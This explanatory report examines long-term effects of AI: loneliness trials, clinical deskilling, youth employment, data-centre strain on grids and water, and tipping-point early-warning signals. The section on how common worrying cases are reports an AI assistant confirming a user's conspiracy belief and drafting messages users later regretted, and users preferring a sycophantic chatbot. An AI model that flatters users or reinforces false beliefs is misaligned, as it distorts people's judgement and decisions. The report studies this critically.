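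Two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This is some evidence of a lasting effect, but the two-week group also reported still using AI less, so the benefit may depend on continuing to use it less. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which could have affected their answers. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%) before the survey at the end of the block.

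Loneliness fell most among people who had held a ChatGPT account the longest. This is what we would expect if AI's effect on loneliness built up over years. However, people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many ways. Daily minutes of use made no difference to the result, which counts slightly against the idea that more exposure leads to more harm.

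In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) looked for lasting effects from a few weeks of chatbot use. A year after a five-week experiment in 2024, they surveyed 114 of its 149 participants. During the experiment, some had used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk through personal struggles and manage stress, while others had carried on as normal. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, dependence on AI or problematic use.

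The sample is too small to settle the question. Some differences as large as 0.43 standard deviations, twice the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues reported, were not statistically significant. Many people in both groups also kept using AI during the year, which would make any difference the experiment created harder to detect. Still, five weeks of assigned use probably didn't cause a large, permanent change.

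Suh and colleagues found that people's motives for using AI in 2024 predicted problematic use in 2025. Those who had turned to AI for company or to escape from their problems scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use than those who hadn't. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. Still, only seven of the 114 participants scored above the middle of the scale. The researchers measured problematic use only once, so the study can't show whether it grew over time.

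For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, and people who started with companionship as their main purpose tended to use them more intensively a year later. Each seems to increase the other, as with job insecurity and distrust in the earlier example, but this evidence is about habits of use and doesn't directly measure harm.

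The study by Zhang and colleagues shows that chatbot habits last for a year, but the link to harm is much weaker. Sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being, and people who engaged more also spent less time with others in person. But the indirect association between initial use and well-being a year later, through continued use, was only about 0.03 standard deviations. The study also can't show that the habits caused lasting harm, because it measured later engagement, time with others and later well-being in the same survey. Unhappiness may just as easily have led people to use chatbots. The study also lost nearly two-thirds of its original sample.

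### How common are the worrying cases?

We can't learn much about rare problems from trials with a few thousand people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. It also wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and some people later regretted sending messages it had drafted.

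Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe problems. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or their health. These figures describe potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe problems rose over that year, especially after May 2025, but we can't infer from this that any individual got worse. Different people may have started to send feedback, or users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues do not determine the cause. They argue that repeated episodes would compound, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances that the belief has shaped. That is plausible,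 but a study of single transcripts can't test it.

They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Similarly, when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Developers who train their systems on this kind of approval may get more of the behaviour that causes harm.

Even a low rate can involve many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues mention, that would be about 1.2 million people. These figures don't show how much of this attachment lasts. The same people could show these signs every week for years, or different people could show them each week and soon lose interest.

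### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The most direct evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared how well doctors at four Polish centres detected adenomas unaided before and after the centres introduced AI to help them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without AI.

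The fall in adenoma detection was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This matters to patients because a missed adenoma may become a cancer. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two short periods and didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the results. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill or were paying less attention because they had got used to relying on prompts. Attention might recover in days, while a lost skill could take months of practice to rebuild. We would need later measurements to know whether the decline continued or went away.

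The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind. A prospective trial is a stronger design, because the researchers decide in advance what they will measure and when. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used that design with doctors at different levels of experience. Experience matters because an expert who loses a skill and a beginner who never acquires it need different kinds of help.

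AI might even improve training for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the result.

Outside colonoscopy, Suh and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, which found that immediate gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. This is closer to the accumulative pattern because the loss develops while the results still look good. A hospital that tracked only the combined performance of doctors and AI would see no sign of the loss until the AI failed.

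### The employment gap among young workers

Changes in employment are harder to attribute to AI, because nobody can assign some young people to an economy with AI and others to an economy without it. In their August 2026 update to the Stanford "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The original study, a year earlier, reported a relative decline of 13%. The gap seems to be growing, although changes in data or method between versions could explain some of the difference.

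We would expect a widening gap if employers were using AI to do the work of beginners, but remote work could also explain it. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. It could then hire fewer young people even if it never used AI.

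One way to separate these explanations is to compare exposed jobs that people can do from home with those they can't. If young workers are falling behind in both, remote work can't fully explain the gap. If they are falling behind only in jobs that can be done from home, AI is a less convincing explanation. Both could also contribute, for example if companies that already found it hard to train beginners remotely were the quickest to replace them with AI.

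Wu's finding that unemployment has not spiked among recent graduates is compatible with the Stanford result. Graduates who can't get a job in software may take one in another field or go back to university, and official statistics don't count people as unemployed if they have stopped looking for work. But the finding limits how much harm we can infer from the gap, because someone who becomes a teacher instead of a programmer may be disappointed but is in a very different position from someone with no job.

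The gap could still matter a great deal later, because today's beginners would normally become the experienced workers of the 2030s and 2040s. If companies hire fewer beginners for ten years, fewer people will know how to check the AI's work, and training replacements would take years. Employment figures from 2026 can't show whether that will happen, since young people may learn the same skills some other way.

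### From weeks to decades

Trials that last a few weeks can show that AI causes a change and can rule out large, fast effects, but they are much less informative about small effects that accumulate. Kirk and colleagues estimated that a month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That is reassuring for one month, but a loss of 0.05 every month, with no recovery, would add up to 0.6 standard deviations in a year, which is a substantial harm. The trial can't rule this out, but it isn't evidence for it either.

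Multiplying the effect of a three-week trial by 17 to estimate the effect of a year would be just as wrong, because people get used to things, change their habits or lose interest. The healing rate matters as much here as it did for the institution in the earlier example, but it is hard to measure in a short trial while people are still using the system.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that using a chatbot adds one unit of harm a week, and that one person heals 10% of the existing harm each week while another heals only 1%.

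| Time of measurement | Harm if 10% heals each week | Harm if 1% heals each week |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 weeks of use | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 weeks after stopping at week 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| After 1 year of continuous use | 10.0 | 40.7 |
| After 10 years of continuous use | 10.0 | 99.5 |

After three weeks the two people are almost indistinguishable, but after ten years the one who heals more slowly has about ten times as much harm as the other. The difference is much easier to see if we measure them again two weeks after they stop using AI, because by then the faster healer has lost nearly a fifth of the harm and the slower one only 2%. This is why follow-ups like the one by Zhao and colleagues are useful even though they are short. We still can't learn from them whether healing slows down after years of use.

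The systems will also change. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model from the same year. Both are already well behind current systems. A finding about how people respond to flattery may hold for newer models, but the size of a measured effect, such as 0.2 standard deviations, probably won't.

Trials that assign individuals to use or avoid AI also can't show how AI changes a whole group, however long they run, because everyone around the participants carries on as before. The people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks could ask a colleague for help because their colleagues were still used to being asked. If a whole workplace had relied on AI for twenty years, fewer people might know the answer, and asking might feel strange. To study that, researchers would need to compare whole workplaces, schools or towns over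 many years.

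## What long-lasting strain do AI data centres put on power, water and climate?

A power plant that supplies an AI data centre may run for forty years, whereas a company can replace a faulty chatbot in an afternoon. Plants and power lines remain until they wear out or someone pays to close them early. A developer can finish a data centre in two or three years, and demand for AI can shift within months, but a new transmission line can take a decade. Whoever approves the line therefore has to guess what customers will need long after today's AI systems are obsolete.

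### How much of the electricity is for AI?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. Data centres of all kinds consumed about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh and projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. That is almost unchanged from the IEA's central forecast of 945 TWh a year earlier.

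These totals include email, video streaming and bank records as well as AI. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while the total rose by 17%, and the IEA expects AI-focused use to triple by 2030. The total grew by 70 TWh, so unless use by other data centres fell, AI-focused ones added at most 70 TWh. Since that was a 50% rise, their use went from at most 140 TWh to at most 210 TWh, less than half of the 485 TWh total. But the IEA classifies whole buildings, so this figure leaves out any AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

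A 3% share is probably manageable for the world as a whole, but data centres cluster. Nearly half of US capacity is in five regions, so a few local grids carry most of the strain.

### Building too little or too much

According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Power plants and transmission lines haven't kept up. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, warned in June 2025 that this gap was making the system less stable. Utilities can't close the gap quickly by ordering more equipment, because orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to meet them. In the meantime, new demand uses up the spare capacity that lets a grid absorb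 a fault or a heatwave.

However, developers ask for much more power than they will use. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of it for data centres, when the state's record peak demand was 91 GW. The operator sorted the queue in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It conditionally placed 66.4 GW in its top tier and another 127.9 GW in a second, and excluded 302.2 GW from its first planning study. Even the top tier alone would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the record peak.

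A utility that builds for every request for power may end up with stranded assets, which fall out of use before they have paid for themselves. Data-centre investment has outgrown what technology companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the IEA expects its pace to depend partly on investor sentiment. A fall in AI share prices could leave a power line in Texas without customers. A utility that waits for certainty risks shortages, so some planners favour adaptive pathways, which tie each stage of construction to actual demand.

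If a data centre closes early, households may have to pay for the power lines built to serve it. Suppose a utility spends $900 million on lines for a data centre and plans to recover $30 million a year from the centre for 30 years, ignoring interest. The centre closes after ten years, with $600 million still unpaid. If the regulator lets the utility charge its one million households instead, each pays an extra $30 a year for the next twenty years.

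Data centres need not raise electricity bills. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more sales, which the IEA says can lower prices. Such a customer can raise prices where supply is tight. Bills also depend on what data centres' contracts require them to pay. In November 2026, the staff of the Texas utility commission proposed that large customers pay the full cost of the facilities that connect them, plus a minimum charge based on the peak demand they sign up for. This would protect households if a data centre ran half empty, but less so if its owner went bankrupt.

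### How a gas plant commits future emissions

Some US developers are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the US projects have started clearing land or building. Reliable on-site supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

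Before construction, a gas plant has to compete with wind, solar or nuclear power on its full cost. Once the owner has paid to build it, a replacement has to cost less than the gas plant's fuel and upkeep alone. This is an ordinary form of lock-in. For example, a 1 GW plant that runs at 60% of its capacity and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour releases about 2.1 million tonnes a year, or about 63 million over 30 years. Closing it after 15 years would prevent half of those emissions, but much of the carbon dioxide already released would stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

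However, the plant's emissions would fall below 0.2 million tonnes a year if the grid connection arrived and the owner kept the plant as a backup, running at 5% of capacity. A forecast based on the number of new plants could therefore be far too high or roughly right, depending on how much their owners later decide to run them.

The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the world's emissions from electricity. Renewables account for two-thirds of planned capacity, according to *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* (Chen, 2025). The researcher Alex de Vries, whom Chen quotes, is concerned that new gas plants will at least extend reliance on fossil fuels.

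### Water in a dry summer

Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through the power plants that supply them. Many cool their servers by evaporating water, which takes the most water on hot days, when residents also use more and rivers run low. A yearly average doesn't show the strain when heat and drought coincide, which is known as a compound event. Suppose a data centre uses 2% of a town's normal annual supply, with half of that in the three hottest months. If a drought halves the supply in those months, the data centre uses 8% of the water available to the town during that time.

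Whether the strain on water supplies builds up depends on the source. A river usually refills in the next wet season, but an aquifer that recharges slowly can lose water every year for decades before a well runs dry. Cooling systems that evaporate less water often need more electricity, so a company that saves water may add to the load on the grid on the hottest days of the year.

Data on how much water and power data centres use are poor. Texas regulators asked 377 data-centre companies about their use of both, and only 28 replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). Figures for chip factories are no better. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, gives two estimates of the water these factories withdraw worldwide in a year, one under 200 billion litres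 and the other 450 billion. Both estimates cover chips for all kinds of computing.

### When data centres leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre hub. Automatic equipment cut off the line and then, as designed, repeatedly reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so each attempt made the voltage dip again. NERC's *Incident Review* counts six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. In that time, about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, roughly what 375,000 Texas homes use on a very hot or cold day. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that this demand came from 60 data centres.

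The data centres had switched to backup power by design. Normally their batteries take over during a dip, and the building returns to grid power moments later. But some also had a control that counts dips and, typically after three within a minute, keeps the building on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

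Each of these settings is a sensible way to protect one building, but having so many on the same few power lines caused a problem that the grid's operators had not anticipated. Operators have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, not of customers. The generators kept producing after the customers dropped off, so frequency and voltage rose. Frequency reached 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. NERC found that neither measure reached a dangerous level, so the claim that Virginia "narrowly avoided" power cuts seems too strong.

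It happened again in February 2025, when PJM, the operator of the regional grid that includes Virginia, lost about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC's chief engineer gave the figure as 1,800 MW. On 22 July 2026 PJM lost about 3,800 MW, its largest such loss ever. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A line had failed, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. An initial drop in demand of about 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which drove more data centres onto backup power and removed about another 1,100 MW roughly a minute later. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

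Frequency rose about twice as much as in 2024, although the grid lost two and a half times as much demand. The frequency data show no sign that the system was close to a threshold. The voltage is more worrying because the first disconnections seem to have caused the later ones, and a bigger cluster would have more buildings that could disconnect in response.

It is fairly clear that the remedy is for data centres to stay connected through brief dips. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said of the 2026 event that they were "disconnecting too early". In its January 2025 review, NERC asked whether its standards should cover large customers. As of August 2026, it was due to file the first such standards by the end of the year, but these won't set a minimum ability to ride through dips. That requirement is expected in 2027, at least two and a half years after the review. By comparison, Dominion's contracts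 to supply data centres grew by 88%, to 40 GW, in the second half of 2024 alone.

### Effects beyond the data centre

An AI system that helps an oil company find and extract more oil may cause emissions that do not appear in any data centre's accounts. Schön and colleagues call harms like this systemic environmental risks, which come more from AI's integration into the economy and infrastructure than from its own use of resources. In their three-level framework, structural conditions such as weak regulation and corporate secrecy enable mechanisms that amplify harm, and these lead to impacts such as depleted resources or lost local knowledge.

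When something becomes more efficient it becomes cheaper, so people use more of it, as the economist William Jevons observed of coal in 1865. Schön and colleagues consider this rebound effect one of the best-supported mechanisms. They cite Meta, which reported that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. The IEA's figures fit this pattern. Energy use per AI task has been falling by a factor of at least ten each year. If that held for the average task in 2025, AI-focused data centres did at least fifteen times as much work with one and a half times the electricity.

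But people might have wanted most of that extra work anyway, because the systems became more capable. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to estimate how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains, which they can't do from growth in total electricity use.

The assessment's evidence for lock-in is stronger for equipment than for habits of thought. Expensive, long-lived equipment clearly makes it costly to change course. Schön and colleagues also argue that the industry's habits of thought have locked it into ever larger models, but they cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched comparable models with a fraction of the computing power, which suggests that companies can still take a different approach.

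Their warning that a failure in one AI system could spread through power, food and water networks is mostly conjecture so far. The Virginia events show that many data centres can drop off a grid at once, but the cause was their backup power settings, not a bad decision by an AI system.

Schön and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their literature review didn't follow a systematic protocol, and one author chose the sources. They also interviewed six experts, two each on farming, oil and gas, and waste, but present the interviews as illustrations rather than evidence. These methods let them identify plausible mechanisms, but not estimate how large or likely the harms are.

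### What could ease the strain

Data centres could help the grid. AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second, so their owners need batteries anyway, and the IEA thinks they could install 20–25 GW of storage by 2030. A utility can also offer a faster connection to a data centre that agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. If a grid is under severe strain for only 50 hours a year, paying a company to pause a training run for those hours may be much cheaper than building a power plant to cover them. A service that answers users in real time is harder to pause, although batteries can help.

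AI may also save energy elsewhere, for instance by running factories more efficiently or helping existing power lines carry more electricity. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules (roughly 3,600 TWh) by 2035. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, and nearly four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. These potential savings are a strong reason to count AI's benefits as well as its harms.

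The two figures aren't equally certain, because the savings depend on many industries removing barriers such as missing skills and fragmented data, while companies are already building the data centres. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel the savings. Energy savings in one region also don't relieve the strain that data centres put on water supplies in another.

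### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to audit data centres that wanted to join the grid and to stop connecting them until the audit was complete. The information he wanted included each project's finances, ownership, power and water use, and efforts to protect its neighbours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that Texas was then giving data-centre developers more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks.

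The pause was narrower than headlines about 1,800 projects implied. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, and postponed its first group study of large customers. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays. The order didn't apply outside ERCOT's territory, such as in El Paso.

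It also exempted projects that supply their own power. The exemption makes sense if the grid is the only concern, but it encourages developers to build on-site gas plants, which can commit the state to decades of emissions. It is unclear how many have done so since August.

On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners noticed some construction permits were still going through. The environmental agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. Permits resumed by 16 November, more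 than three weeks before the full findings were due. At the end of November there was still no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended.

So a governor could halt a large part of an industry's expansion within a day, without a new law, and his office could undo part of the halt just as easily. Officials warned that the pause could also disrupt planning by affecting ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

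The pause was most effective at getting answers. Only 7% of companies had replied to the earlier survey on water and power. The audit was far more demanding, with over 250 questions according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026), but a connection to the grid was now at stake. By 3 December, 95% of projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

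Most of those answers may stay private. ERCOT plans to publish a combined report and asked more than 400 projects for permission to release their individual figures on energy, water and noise. Six had indicated they were open to it. ERCOT then offered to publish each project's county instead of its exact location. Disclosure remains voluntary, and regulators will not name the projects that refuse.

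## When does a slow build-up turn into a sudden change, and can it be seen coming?

When thousands of megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid in July 2026, operators restored the balance within nine minutes. Other sudden changes are much harder to undo. A lake that has turned from clear to murky may stay murky even after people remove the pollution that clouded it. Such a shift begins at what researchers call a tipping point, a threshold that comes from feedback inside the system.

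The institution in the first worked example stopped working above 80 units of strain only because that limit was built into the example. The strain itself behaved the same at 81 units as at 79, so there was no threshold of this kind. A slightly richer model produces a threshold without having one built in, and it also shows what an observer might notice beforehand.

### A model that tips

dx/dt = a + x − x³

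Here x is the condition of the system, a is the outside pressure on it, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. For instance, x could be how heavily a hospital's doctors rely on AI to read scans, and a could be how strongly costs and deadlines push them to use it. The units are arbitrary, and a negative x means reliance is below the middle of the scale.

The x term is a feedback that pushes the system away from the middle of the scale. When reliance is high, few doctors keep up their skills, so doctors rely on AI even more. When reliance is low, doctors keep their skills and need AI less. The −x³ term counteracts this feedback, weakly near the middle and strongly far from it.

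The system rests wherever dx/dt is zero. With no pressure (a = 0), this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The middle point is unstable, so the slightest push sends x towards −1 or 1. Two otherwise identical hospitals under the same pressure could therefore settle at very different levels of reliance, depending on where they started.

Suppose a hospital starts at x = −1 and the pressure, a, rises very slowly from 0. The resting points satisfy a = x³ − x, so the low one moves up gradually, reaching −0.9 when a is 0.17 and −0.8 when a is 0.29. For negative x, x³ − x peaks at about 0.385, when x = −0.58. At that pressure the low resting point meets the hilltop and both disappear. If a rises any further, x climbs to about 1.15, a move of 1.73, compared with 0.42 over the whole rise in a from 0 to 0.385.

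Lowering a to 0.38 again doesn't bring the hospital back, because the high resting point still exists and the hospital stays there. Even with a at zero, x stays at 1. The high resting point disappears only when a falls below about −0.385. This gap between the two thresholds, 0.385 and −0.385, is called hysteresis. Removing the pressure to use AI wouldn't be enough to bring the hospital back. The managers would have to push against AI use as hard as they had once pushed for it.

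Cod in the Northwest Atlantic may be a real example. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* describes how the stocks collapsed in the 1990s, which led to a moratorium on fishing. Thirty years later there were few signs of recovery.

A jump in this sense is "sudden" because it is far out of proportion to the last small increase in pressure, but it can still take a long time, and in a society it might take years. If a stays at 0.40, just past the threshold, x needs about 19 time units to get from −1 to 1, and it spends most of that time moving slowly past −0.58. If the pressure drops back below 0.385 early enough, the hospital returns to low reliance.

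### Why recovery slows near the threshold

Suppose a month of staff shortages makes the doctors rely on AI a little more than usual, which moves x a small distance u from its resting point. If we put x + u into the equation and ignore u² and u³, which are tiny when u is small, we get du/dt = (1 − 3x²)u. At the low resting point 1 − 3x² is negative, so the disturbance shrinks. The size of 1 − 3x² is the recovery rate, which falls from 2 at x = −1 to 0.47 at x = −0.7 and reaches zero at the threshold. Researchers call this slower recovery near a threshold critical slowing down. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* notes that mathematicians can prove it for a broad class of tipping points, so it isn't specific to this equation.

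Slow recovery can be detected in ordinary records, even if nobody observes the individual shocks. When small random shocks keep hitting the system, the correlation between readings one time unit apart is e^(−recovery rate). This correlation rises from about 0.14 at x = −1 to about 0.63 at x = −0.7, so each reading is more like the one before. Readings also vary more widely, because the effects of old shocks haven't faded when new ones arrive. If the shocks stay equally strong, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so it rises about fourfold between the same two points.

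| Pressure (a) | Low resting point (x) | Recovery rate | Correlation between readings | Variance compared with the start | Push needed to tip the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.171 | −0.9 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.288 | −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.357 | −0.7 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.384 | −0.6 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 25 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the distance from the resting point to the hilltop. The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the approximation is inaccurate so close to the threshold and an ordinary shock would probably tip the system before it got that close.

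An observer who tracked only the average would see x drift from −1 to −0.7 as the pressure rose 93% of the way to the threshold. The correlation and variance change much more, but mostly late in the build-up. When the pressure is three-quarters of the way to the threshold, the correlation has reached only 0.40.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) brings together work suggesting that signals like these may be generic, appearing in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. That would be very useful for AI and society, because an observer could look for the signals without knowing the equations that govern the system. Scheffer and colleagues also warned that predicting a tipping point is extremely difficult.

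### Tests in lakes, marshes and the laboratory

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web. They also monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The second lake makes this unusually good evidence, because a change in the weather would have affected both. But this was a single experiment, and the researchers knew which lake to watch.

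Another approach is to measure recovery directly. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* used series of aerial images to show that European marshes recovered more slowly where flooding stressed them more. Transplant experiments in Europe and North America supported the result. Direct measurements of recovery were more informative than indirect statistics such as variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings).

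*Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming* describes a laboratory test in which researchers repeatedly disturbed populations of algae at different temperatures and compared their recovery with a model's predictions. Recovery rates and autocorrelation followed the model fairly well at lower temperatures. Variability rose more steadily with warming than the model predicted, so even in a controlled setting the signals don't all behave as expected.

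In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) found that autocorrelation rose before several abrupt shifts in the ancient climate. However, because they started from known shifts, their study doesn't show how often autocorrelation rises without a shift following.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long-term plankton data from nine lakes, which included stable periods as well as shifts. They first asked which changes were true critical transitions, meaning jumps through a threshold like the one in the model. To count as one, a jump in the data also had to come from a self-reinforcing feedback, follow a gradual change in conditions, leave the data in two distinct clusters, and show hysteresis.

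Of the 18 cases (plant and animal plankton in each of nine lakes), only four fitted this description. In several lakes with well-known "regime shifts", at least one kind of plankton had changed abruptly for some other reason. Most of the warning signals predicted change no better than chance, even though O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the data processing most likely to make them succeed. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly.

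This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the signals on society, because lakes are the textbook example of tipping points and ecologists have counted the plankton in some of them for decades. The earlier successes still show that slowing down is real, but they came mostly from experiments or from places where researchers could compare different levels of stress. This suggests that the weakness is in passively monitoring a single record.

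### When the signals fail

The records in O'Brien and colleagues' study covered 9 to 30 years before any transition, with a median of 17, which is short for detecting a change in correlation. Suppose the true correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.63, and we compare eight yearly readings from early in a record with eight later ones. The standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 0.45, almost as large as the difference. With 100 readings in each period, it would be about 0.13, and the change would be obvious. Measurement errors make the change harder to detect because they add variation unrelated to recovery.

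False alarms have several causes. Variance rises when shocks get bigger, even if the system still recovers from them just as quickly. A survey that starts averaging its results over several months shows a higher correlation between successive readings, even if only the method has changed.

Genuine warning signals can also appear when no jump follows. In the earlier example of job insecurity and distrust, each pressure healed by 10% a year, and coupling between them counteracted the healing. A shock that hit both equally would fade by only 5% a year with 5% coupling, and not at all with 10%. An observer would see the classic slowing of recovery as the coupling grew, but the system has no second resting point to jump to. Above 10% coupling, it would keep getting worse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, point out that the signals can't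 by themselves distinguish a catastrophic shift from a milder one.

Even a fairly accurate signal would produce many false alarms if tipping were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five hospitals out of 100 are close to a threshold, and a test flags four of them but also flags one in five of the others. The test would raise 23 alarms, and 19 would be false.

Some tipping happens without warning. At a = 0.288 the model has a recovery rate of 0.92 and looks fairly healthy, but a single push larger than 0.48 sends it over the hilltop. Earlier readings can't show that such a push is coming. At most, they can show that the system has become easier to tip, which is closer to Kasirzadeh's idea of lost resilience than to a forecast.

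A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can adjust, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe as rate-induced tipping. If AI took over the routine reading of scans over the next twenty years, medical schools might cope well because they could redesign their training. If it took two years, a whole cohort of doctors might qualify without learning to check the AI's work. Both cases could end at the same level of automation, so people looking for a dangerous level would miss the problem.

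Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also report models in which recovery speeds up before a transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall. This can happen when the hilltop moves closer to the resting point while the slope that pulls the system back stays steep. A fall in variance and autocorrelation therefore does not prove that a system is safe.

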